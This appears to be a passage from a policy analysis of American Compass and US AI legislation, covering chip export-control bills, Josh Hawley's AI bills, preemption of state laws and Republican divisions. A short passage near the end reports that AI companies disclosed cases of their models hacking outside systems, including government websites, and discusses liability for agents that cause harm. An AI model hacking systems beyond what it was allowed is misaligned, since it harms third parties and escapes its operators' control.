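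American Compass says these thresholds closely follow existing Commerce Department controls, so a bill with identical numbers could have copied them from the government rather than from American Compass.

### From the GAIN AI Act to Cass's testimony

In September 2025, before the paper came out, American Compass joined Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards, in a letter supporting the GAIN AI Act. The bill, from Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, would have made chipmakers offer their advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China and other countries of concern. It was much milder than the ban American Compass proposed soon afterward, but it was based on the same concern about scarce supply.

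The Senate put the GAIN AI Act in its version of the fiscal 2026 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy bill. Members try to attach other measures to the NDAA because Congress always passes it. Nvidia, with White House backing, successfully lobbied to have the GAIN AI Act removed. Banks later said the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists against the bill. The Senate passed the final NDAA 77-20 and Trump signed it in December 2025, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Scott Highlights Banking Wins in FY26 NDAA, Condemns CCP Influence* (2025). The final law still included the FIGHT China Act, which restricts American investment in Chinese technology.

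American Compass had lost its first fight over chips the same month the H200 was approved for sale to China. On January 14, 2026, Cass testified before the House Foreign Affairs Committee at a hearing on the AI race with China. He opened by saying that advanced computing power was essential to the AI era and that America should deny it to foreign adversaries, then said he had copied the statement word for word from the administration's own AI Action Plan. He called the reversal on the H200 inexplicable and said business executives seemed to have reshaped American policy.

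He gave three reasons for a ban. Computing power increasingly determines what a country can do economically and militarily. America has about five times as much of it as China, partly because of export controls. Chips are in short supply, so sending them to China would slow American companies as well as help Chinese ones. He then endorsed the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill from the committee's chairman, Brian Mast, as "an important step forward".

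A week later the committee approved the bill 42-2. Mast had already introduced it in December, and a vote that lopsided probably didn't depend on Cass's testimony. Chairmen tend to call witnesses who agree with them. But the invitation does show that Mast thought Cass would be useful, perhaps because a conservative economist with friends in the administration could attack its policy without sounding like a Democrat.

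### The three bills and the five recommendations

By mid-2026 the campaign had settled on three bills. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes the versions negotiators had reached by early December.

The **AI OVERWATCH Act** would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Congress would have 30 days to block a license for other advanced chips, much as it can review major arms sales. The bill also covers Chinese companies that use advanced chips remotely in overseas data centers.

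The **Chip Security Act** would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42-0.

The **MATCH Act**, which the committee approved 36-8, would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from foreign companies such as ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. Allied governments would first have 150 days to align their own controls. An earlier version would have banned servicing of restricted tools in China outright, but negotiators changed it to require American permission instead.

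Set beside the paper, the bills match like this:

| Recommendation | Closest bill | Fit | Earlier source of the idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban chip sales | AI OVERWATCH Act, December 2025 | Partial: a temporary ban on the best chips, review of others | Existing controls and the April 2025 H20 ban |
| Ban equipment sales | MATCH Act, 2026 | Fairly close | House China committee report, October 2025 |
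| Fund enforcement | None of the three | None | AI Action Plan, July 2025, on stronger monitoring |
| Verify location | Chip Security Act, May 2025 | Close for chips; equipment left out | The bill itself |
| Protect whistleblowers | Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, April 2025 | Close, but not one of the three | The bill itself |

American Compass endorsed the ideas in the last two rows but did not originate them. Both bills existed before the paper, which cites them in its footnotes.

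The AI OVERWATCH Act came after the paper and shares its goal, so Mast's staff may have drawn on it. But the bill's most distinctive feature, the 30-day congressional review, isn't among the paper's recommendations, and the bill leaves the H200 open to licensing, while American Compass wanted a ban on every data-center chip.

The MATCH Act is where American Compass most plausibly had real influence. The think tank proposed that Washington use the foreign direct product rule, which lets it control foreign goods made with American technology, but only after allies had a chance to impose their own controls. The bill's 150-day grace period works in a similar way. But American Compass says in its footnotes that its suggestions are broadly in line with an October 7, 2025 report from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which had already recommended countrywide controls on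 equipment with the same rule as a backstop. The grace period may be American Compass's own contribution, or it may be an obvious idea to anyone considering how the Dutch and Japanese would react.

So the ideas seem to have passed mostly from Congress to American Compass. The group added a populist case for them, which presented chips as the next solar panels and opposing Nvidia as a way to defend American industry.

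### What the opponents say

Nvidia's first objection to the GAIN AI Act was that the shortage didn't exist. The company said it would never deprive American customers to serve others, and that it had plenty of the older H100 and H200 chips. American Compass could answer with Huang's own statement that "everything's sold out". Both could be true if the shortage was in the newest chips. But factories and memory suppliers have limited capacity, and Cass told the committee that memory and the packaging of finished chips had become bottlenecks. Making more old chips for China could therefore still mean fewer new ones for Americans, though neither side has publicly established how many fewer.

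Nvidia has also argued that China's military was unlikely to depend on American technology. American Compass replies that the distinction between military and civilian buyers means little in China because the government makes private firms and universities share their work with the armed forces. It also cites reports that the military had asked for H20 chips, although its source for those reports is a post on X.

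The Semiconductor Industry Association, the chipmakers' trade group, has long warned that broad controls imposed by America alone hand sales to foreign competitors and shrink the revenue that pays for research. Cass dismissed the research argument, saying that these companies are among the most profitable in the world and that investors are eager to give them more money. His argument holds for Nvidia, which has told investors to expect no revenue from China, though it still made $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips. It is weaker for equipment makers such as ASML, which expects China to supply about 20% of its revenue this year. The better reply to the worry about foreign competitors is the MATCH Act, which would put Dutch and Japanese toolmakers under rules similar to the tighter ones their American rivals already face.

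Researchers at two Washington think tanks have objected that controls may backfire. Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) argued in 2025 that restrictions give China a stronger reason to build its own chip industry while reducing American firms' sales. John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution argued that the success of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek showed how a shortage of chips can push engineers to use them more efficiently.

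American Compass has a decent answer to the CSIS argument. If Beijing is going to build a chip industry anyway, selling it chips delays nothing and helps Chinese AI in the meantime. But this assumes that Chinese companies would buy Huawei's chips just as eagerly if they could also buy Nvidia's, which seems doubtful, since guaranteed customers help a struggling manufacturer a lot. As for Villasenor's argument, efficiency helps, but an efficient company is still better off with more chips. American Compass notes that DeepSeek's market share collapsed after it ran short of H20s, and that only two of 22 notable Chinese models were reportedly trained on Chinese chips.

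The White House opposed all three bills. A president has an obvious reason to resist a bill that lets Congress block his licenses, because he may want to trade chip access for something else in talks with Beijing, and such a law would take away that leverage. Cass replied that export control policy is ultimately the responsibility of Congress, and that officials should have to explain their licensing decisions to the public. The Constitution supports the first point, since it gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce. His testimony didn't address whether the country would negotiate better with the president's options limited.

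### The 2027 defense bill

Banks and his allies tried again in 2026 to attach their chip bills to the NDAA. In mid-July, a news item reproduced by Senator Banks's office, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), reported that all three measures would go into a package of amendments to the Senate version. But *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) reported that Senate Democrats had blocked their chamber's version over the war in Iran and that the House had passed its own by only 216-212.

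American Compass sent its second letter on August 27, jointly with the Foundation for American Innovation and Heritage Action, the Heritage Foundation's lobbying arm. The groups asked Speaker Mike Johnson and Majority Leader Steve Scalise to keep the "urgently needed bills" in the final text, according to *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs* (Chalfant, 2026). The partnership made sense because House Republican leaders could ignore American Compass, a small think tank that often annoys them on taxes, but Heritage Action was harder to dismiss as unconservative. The bills had reached the Senate text six weeks earlier, so the letter could only help keep them there.

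In late September, Mills (2026) reported in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* that Nvidia and its competitor AMD were lobbying the administration to remove or soften the provisions. It looked like a repeat of the previous year.

In November, news reports said that Huang had an affair with Alice Huang, a former executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips. American officials reportedly suspect her of ties to Chinese intelligence. Lawmakers and advocates said the news made the chip measures more likely to pass, according to Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026). Two days after that report, Johnson said consensus was growing in Congress for limits on chip exports, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026).

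The last holdout was Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee. He first signaled his support for the bills on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). That day he also chaired a hearing at which Huang conceded that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang denied Nvidia had knowingly sold restricted chips to anyone diverting them to China, and that he described Fleet Intelligence, the company's new software for locating its chips. On Monday of that week, Nvidia had announced that it would require foreign cloud companies that specialize in AI to use the software. This policy includes much of what the Chip Security Act would require, and it weakens any claim that tracking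 is impractical. Banks remarked at the hearing that Huang now seemed to support a bill his company had fought.

With Scott's approval, negotiators had agreed to put all three measures in the NDAA. As of December 4, they had not released the final text and Congress had not voted on it. The scandal probably did more than American Compass's letters to persuade the leaders, but the bills were ready to use because their sponsors and outside groups, including American Compass, had spent months promoting them.

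Trump could still object. During the hearing, he posted that the investigation of Nvidia should be tough, but that Huang should be free to carry on if it found nothing important, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026). Vetoing the chip limits would mean vetoing the whole defense bill, and Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) suggested that he might have to bargain.

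## Hawley's AI bills and the Republican split over regulation

Most Republicans on the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted for the chip bills, which would control what American companies sell abroad. Far fewer Republicans support Josh Hawley's effort to regulate what AI companies do in the United States.

Hawley was fighting technology companies before American Compass opened. In 2019, his first year in the Senate, he proposed taking away large platforms' protection under Section 230 unless they could show they moderated posts without political bias. Section 230 is the 1996 law that generally stops people from suing a website over what its users post. He has favored lawsuits ever since. The Kansas City Star's *Josh Hawley’s solution to concerns about artificial intelligence?* (2023) quotes him calling an individual right to sue "a powerful way to check the company's power", and generally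 more effective than relying on administrators.

In June 2023 Hawley applied the same idea to AI. With Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, he introduced a bill to deny AI companies Section 230 immunity in cases about what their generative models produce. That December he asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which any senator can block, and Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected. American Compass did not take up AI until 2025, so Hawley can't have gotten his basic approach to AI from the group.

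### The six bills

By June 2026 Hawley had six main AI bills, each with a Democratic partner. His office listed them in *Hawley Op-Ed* (2026), above a reprint of his Free Press article.

| Bill | Main Democratic partner | Introduced | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act | Blumenthal | July 2025 | Lawsuits over data and creative work |
| AI LEAD Act | Dick Durbin | September 2025 | Product liability |
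| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Blumenthal | September 2025 | Mandatory government testing |
| GUARD Act | Blumenthal | October 2025 | Bans and criminal penalties to protect minors |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Mark Warner | November 2025 | Reports on jobs lost to AI |
| GRID Act | Blumenthal | February 2026 | Separate power supply for data centers |

The first two bills would send disputes to court. The AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act would let people sue a company that used their personal data or copyrighted work without their express consent, for instance to train a model. AI companies have argued that training on copyrighted work is fair use, which requires no permission. The bill would give writers and artists a claim even if courts accepted that argument.

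The AI LEAD Act, which Durbin leads, would treat AI systems as products. A person harmed by a chatbot could sue its developer for a defective design or a failure to warn, as with a faulty car. Federal and state attorneys general could sue too. Congress wouldn't have to predict every way AI might go wrong, but someone would have to be hurt before anyone could sue.

The risk evaluation bill would set up a program at the Department of Energy to test advanced models before release. Developers who refused to take part could not deploy their models and would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill is a big step for Hawley, who said in 2023 that he preferred lawsuits to administrators.

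The GUARD Act goes furthest in banning things outright. According to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), the bill would bar companies from offering minors AI companions that simulate friendship or emotional relationships, and would require every chatbot to disclose that it is not a human or a licensed professional. Companies would face criminal penalties if their chatbots engaged in sexually explicit conduct with minors or urged them toward self-harm or violence.

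The job impacts bill is the mildest of the six, since it would not stop anyone from replacing workers with AI. It would require large companies and federal agencies to report to the Labor Department every quarter on layoffs caused by AI, along with related hiring and retraining, and the department would publish the results. Companies have reasons to hide AI's role in layoffs and also to exaggerate it, since it sounds better to investors than weak sales. The figures would therefore depend on how strictly the department defined a layoff caused by AI.

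The GRID Act would require data centers to have their own power source, so that other customers don't pay for it, and to disclose their current and expected utility use, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026).

The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the GUARD Act on April 30, 2026, while parents whose children had died or harmed themselves watched. The risk evaluation bill was still waiting for a floor vote in mid-September, when Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders to demand one. Any of the six bills that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

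American Compass shares several of Hawley's concerns, but its connection to his remedies is weaker. The group held its summit on age verification the same year Hawley introduced the GUARD Act, which originally required chatbot companies to check users' ages. But age checks had many other supporters on the right, including the Heritage Foundation, which helped hold the summit. American Compass has also treated AI mostly as a jobs issue, which is the subject of Hawley's bill with Warner, but a populist senator could easily have thought of counting layoffs without a think tank's help.

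The wording that most suggests a link to American Compass is in the risk evaluation bill. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) quotes the bill's description of the "adverse AI incidents" that the government would test for. They include loss of control over a system and its use as a weapon by a foreign adversary, but also "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". Competition and labor markets are unusual subjects for a safety test, and they are two of American Compass's favorite subjects. But they are also two of Hawley's, and the phrase is too general to identify its author.

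Hawley has weaker personal ties to American Compass than Rubio and Vance do. Jacob Reses worked for Hawley long before becoming an American Compass fellow. As the group's executive director, Cass interviewed Hawley about the hypocrisy of "woke capital" and the need for economic policy that puts workers and families first.

### The fight over state laws

While Hawley was trying to add federal rules for AI, other Republicans were seeking preemption, meaning federal action that overrides state AI laws. Supporters say that a company can't sensibly build one model to satisfy fifty legislatures, and that small firms would suffer most from trying. Opponents reply that overriding the states leaves the public with very little protection if Congress has passed no AI law.

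In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into their tax bill. Cruz championed a Senate version that used federal broadband money to pressure states into complying. Hawley fought the moratorium, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99-1 to remove it. In November Republicans were again circulating language to block enforcement of state AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*).

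President Trump then acted without Congress. In an executive order signed in December 2025, he directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funds from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. The order couldn't repeal state laws, but it called for a federal bill to override them, with exceptions for areas such as child safety.

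Three months earlier, in another column for WORLD, *The right's looming war over AI*, Brad Littlejohn of American Compass had warned that conservatives would judge the administration by whether it acted to protect "our human future". The order did little to reassure conservatives who saw state legislatures as their best protection. In June 2026 Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, called preemption "bad policy" and "even worse politics", days after the attorney general he had picked sued OpenAI, according to the Institute for Family Studies' reprint of a Politico article, *A GOP revolt over AI is taking shape* (2026).

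By then members of Congress had begun to offer federal rules in exchange for preempting state laws. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, drafted a House bill that would override state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. A safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

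The Senate version of this bargain is more surprising because Cruz is helping to write it. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report on talks between Cruz, Majority Leader John Thune and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their draft would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. It would let the government block the release of some models it judged unsafe, subject to challenge in federal court, and would override state AI laws. By mid-September the negotiators had published no text and were still arguing about who would run the tests.

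Cruz and Hawley are closer on catastrophic risk than their history suggests. They differ more over everyday harms. Cruz said the talks were about biological and nuclear threats, while Hawley also wants remedies for teenagers harmed by chatbots and families with higher electricity bills. Hawley relies heavily on lawsuits, so it matters a great deal whether a federal law would also override the state liability law that people already use to sue.

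### The gala on June 2, 2026

American Compass gave Hawley his most prominent audience for these arguments at its second New World Gala, in Washington's National Building Museum. Hours earlier, Trump had signed another executive order on AI. The Dispatch reported that the order asked leading companies to voluntarily let the government review new models for cyber and national security threats 30 days before releasing them. Hawley's risk evaluation bill would instead require testing before release.

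Hawley built the keynote around a moral covenant, which he traced to the Puritans who sailed to Massachusetts on the *Arbella* in 1630. In *The American Covenant's Answer to AI* (2026), an essay version of the speech for the religious magazine First Things, he borrows a distinction from their leader, John Winthrop, between the liberty to do whatever one pleases, which lets the strong oppress the weak, and the liberty to do what is "good, just, and honest". Hawley argues that Americans have repeatedly shaped their economy to fit the second kind. One of his examples is the Homestead Act of 1862, under which Abraham Lincoln offered settlers 160 acres of public land during the Civil War.

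Hawley told the gala that AI would not choose that sort of liberty if left to itself. "It will gather power into the fewest hands the world has ever seen," he said, according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley Keynotes American Compass New World Gala* (2026). He then said Republicans could be either "the party of the boardroom", which judges a policy by what it does to a stock, or "the party of the covenant", which stands for the worker, the family and the small town.

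The Homestead Act supports part of Hawley's case because it is a good reply to Republicans who think the free market built the country by itself. American Compass makes the same reply when it defends industrial policy. But handing out land is very different from deciding which AI models are safe to release, and Hawley named no bill in the keynote passages his office published. He gave more detail a week later in The Free Press, where he organized his case around jobs, data centers and safety.

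At the dinner where Hawley spoke, Cass launched a project, Reclaiming American Citizenship, which American Compass said would extend its work beyond economics to communal and national life. Hawley's talk of covenants fits that project better than it fits the group's older papers on tariffs.

About 500 people attended. The Dispatch reported seeing lobbyists, foreign dignitaries, congressional aides, and writers of the new right such as Sohrab Ahmari. Administration officials included Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, FTC commissioner Mark Meador, and Pierre Yared, acting chair of the Council of Economic Advisers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also spoke. Senior staff of Vance and Rubio were there too.

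The Dispatch noted that Hawley was careful not to criticize the president, but it read the speech as an "implicit indictment" of Vance's position on AI and his relationships with Silicon Valley investors. That reading seems fair, because Vance had spent the previous year arguing that workers and technologists share the same interests, whereas Hawley described a party that had to choose between them. Axios' *Inside Josh Hawley's anti-AI strategy* (2026) had already named Hawley as a possible 2028 presidential contender, so he had a personal reason to contrast himself with a likely rival. Still, "the party of the boardroom" could describe many Republicans besides Vance, and much of the keynote repeated what Hawley had been saying for months. In September 2025 he had told the National Conservatism conference that AI as currently developed "only entrenches the power" of people who already have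 the most, according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *ICYMI*.

Inviting Hawley was a risk for American Compass. The group gave its best platform of the year to a senator whose speech sounded like an attack on Vance, its most powerful friend. The invitation shows that American Compass had some independence and thought Hawley's case deserved a hearing, but it doesn't show that the group backed his bills.

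### What Hawley's critics say

James Pethokoukis, a policy analyst at the American Enterprise Institute who writes a newsletter in favor of faster technological progress, thinks Hawley has turned against the ambitious innovation he used to call for. In *Luddite's lament*, Pethokoukis (2025) recalls a 2019 article in which Hawley complained that American innovation had shrunk from the Moon landing to smartphones and social media, and said he wanted the country to dream again of curing diseases and reaching the stars. Six years later, in Pethokoukis's view, Hawley was delivering an "anti-AI screed".

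The charge has some merit, because AI is speeding up scientific research, which a senator who wants cures should welcome. Hawley's answer is that AI is "not inherently a blessing or a curse", as he put it in The Free Press, but a tool whose effects depend on choices that shouldn't be left to venture capitalists and engineers. This is reasonable up to a point. Rules that slow the construction of data centers might delay a cancer drug, although a rule against AI companions for twelve-year-olds won't.

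Libertarians object more to Hawley's remedies than to his concerns. According to a Morning Answer Chicago headline, Jessica Melugin, who works on technology policy at the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, thinks Hawley's concerns are legitimate but his "government-first conclusions" are wrong. Hawley would probably say that lawsuits put citizens first, not government. That defense works for the two liability bills, but not for a federal testing program or criminal penalties for chatbot companies.

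The GUARD Act has also drawn criticism from civil liberties groups and privacy advocates, who consider its language too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*. Any ban for minors poses a practical problem, because a company can't enforce it without finding out every user's age.

Cruz would rather loosen federal rules than add to them. In September 2025, the same month Hawley introduced his liability and testing bills, Cruz proposed letting AI companies apply for temporary exemptions from federal regulations. This approach reflects a worry that the United States would lose to China if it slowed down, which is the objection Hawley hears most from other Republicans. At a hearing he chaired on September 30, 2026, Rick Scott of Florida and Joni Ernst of Iowa stressed that the country had to keep up with Chinese AI.

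At the hearing, Hawley replied by treating an AI agent as an ordinary product. If a company makes one recklessly and it crashes a hospital emergency room or shuts down a bank, he said, "it's the people who made it who should be responsible". His examples had some basis, since AI companies had disclosed several cases in which their models hacked outside systems, including government websites. His reply doesn't fully answer the worry about China, because liability costs money, but car and drug companies have faced liability for decades and still compete abroad.

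The day after the hearing, Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported that Hawley and the Connecticut Democrat Chris Murphy had introduced a bill on this problem. As Hawley had described it, developers would be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment, and criminal hacking laws would clearly apply to both. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor who testified, urged a tougher rule of strict liability for developers, which would make them pay for harm however careful they had been. He also pointed out that hacking laws often require proof of intent, a standard written with human criminals in mind. If a company's agent did something nobody intended, Hawley's recklessness test would be easier to meet than an intent test but harder to meet than strict liability.

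### The split since the gala

Two weeks after the gala, Hawley took his argument to the Teamsters' national convention in Las Vegas, where he attacked Amazon and other AI giants. He told the union that "mega corporations" had "lost their moral compass", according to Axios' *Republican Sen. Josh Hawley rips AI "cheerleaders," backs Teamsters union agenda* (2026). The House had just passed his Faster Labor Contracts Act, which would stop employers from dragging out union negotiations. That bill isn't about AI, but it would strengthen workers' bargaining position in a way none of the six AI bills does, and Cass thinks workers need bargaining power most.

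In September, current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that their own products could threaten human existence. Hawley and Blumenthal used the moment to press for their testing bill, telling congressional leaders that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax and that House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress should not smother innovation.

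On September 29 Trump and Johnson met AI executives at the White House, where the companies signed safety commitments that Trump called "morally binding". The next day Hawley held his hearing and asked for legally binding ones. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined Hawley's invitation to testify. OpenAI said it had received the invitation only the Friday before and was working with Congress on safety legislation.

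Other Republican leaders were somewhere in between. Thune thought the country would eventually need at least "light touch" regulation, while Johnson preferred a voluntary framework, according to Raw Story's *MAGA senator creating a mess for Trump over president's newest obsession* (2026), which summarizes a Politico report. Politico also reported that Hawley had rebuilt alliances with Democrats that had frayed after he voted against certifying the 2020 election.

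After Republicans lost both houses of Congress in November, Hawley went further and called for a moratorium on data centers. He included it in a post on X listing what Senate Republicans should do in their last six weeks in the majority, along with defunding Planned Parenthood and suspending the gas tax. He was the first Republican senator to back a moratorium, according to *In first for a GOP senator, Hawley calls for data center moratorium* (Merino, 2026). His spokesperson said the pause should last until Congress guaranteed that data centers would not raise people's rates. His demand is narrower than that of Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who want to pause construction while Congress writes rules for AI itself.

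Hawley knew that the issue could win votes. Voters in Festus, Missouri, had defeated every council incumbent on the ballot who supported a $6 billion data center, as he recounted in The Free Press. Some other Republicans partly agree with him. Roger Marshall of Kansas supports local moratoriums, and Jon Husted of Ohio sponsored a bill to make technology companies pay for the power and infrastructure that their data centers need. Democrats blocked Husted's bill, which Trump had said he would sign. Hawley and Trump therefore want something similar on electricity prices, but they disagree about whether to stop building data centers in the meantime.

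Matt Hasan, an economist and AI strategist, told Newsweek that Hawley had found a real problem but chosen a "blunt and economically costly" solution. He argued that charging developers for the extra costs they create would be cheaper. Hawley's own GRID Act comes close to doing that, so the moratorium looks more like a way to force a vote than a policy he wants for its own sake.

The moratorium is also hard to reconcile with American Compass's position on chips. The group told Congress that America's lead in computing power was worth protecting and that every chip sent to China was one an American company couldn't use. If the country stopped building data centers, many American companies would have nowhere to put those chips.

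Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favors faster adoption of AI, warned in *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026) that populists in both parties could join to pass construction bans, development pauses and heavy taxes on AI companies. He would prefer an alliance of moderates that made data centers pay their fair share for electricity and spent more on safety research. When Democrats take over the Senate in January, Hawley will have more potential partners but lose the subcommittee chairmanship that let him call hearings. Any bill they write together would also face a likely veto from Trump. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), written for the Cato Institute, argued that the likely veto should push the new Congress toward lighter rules.
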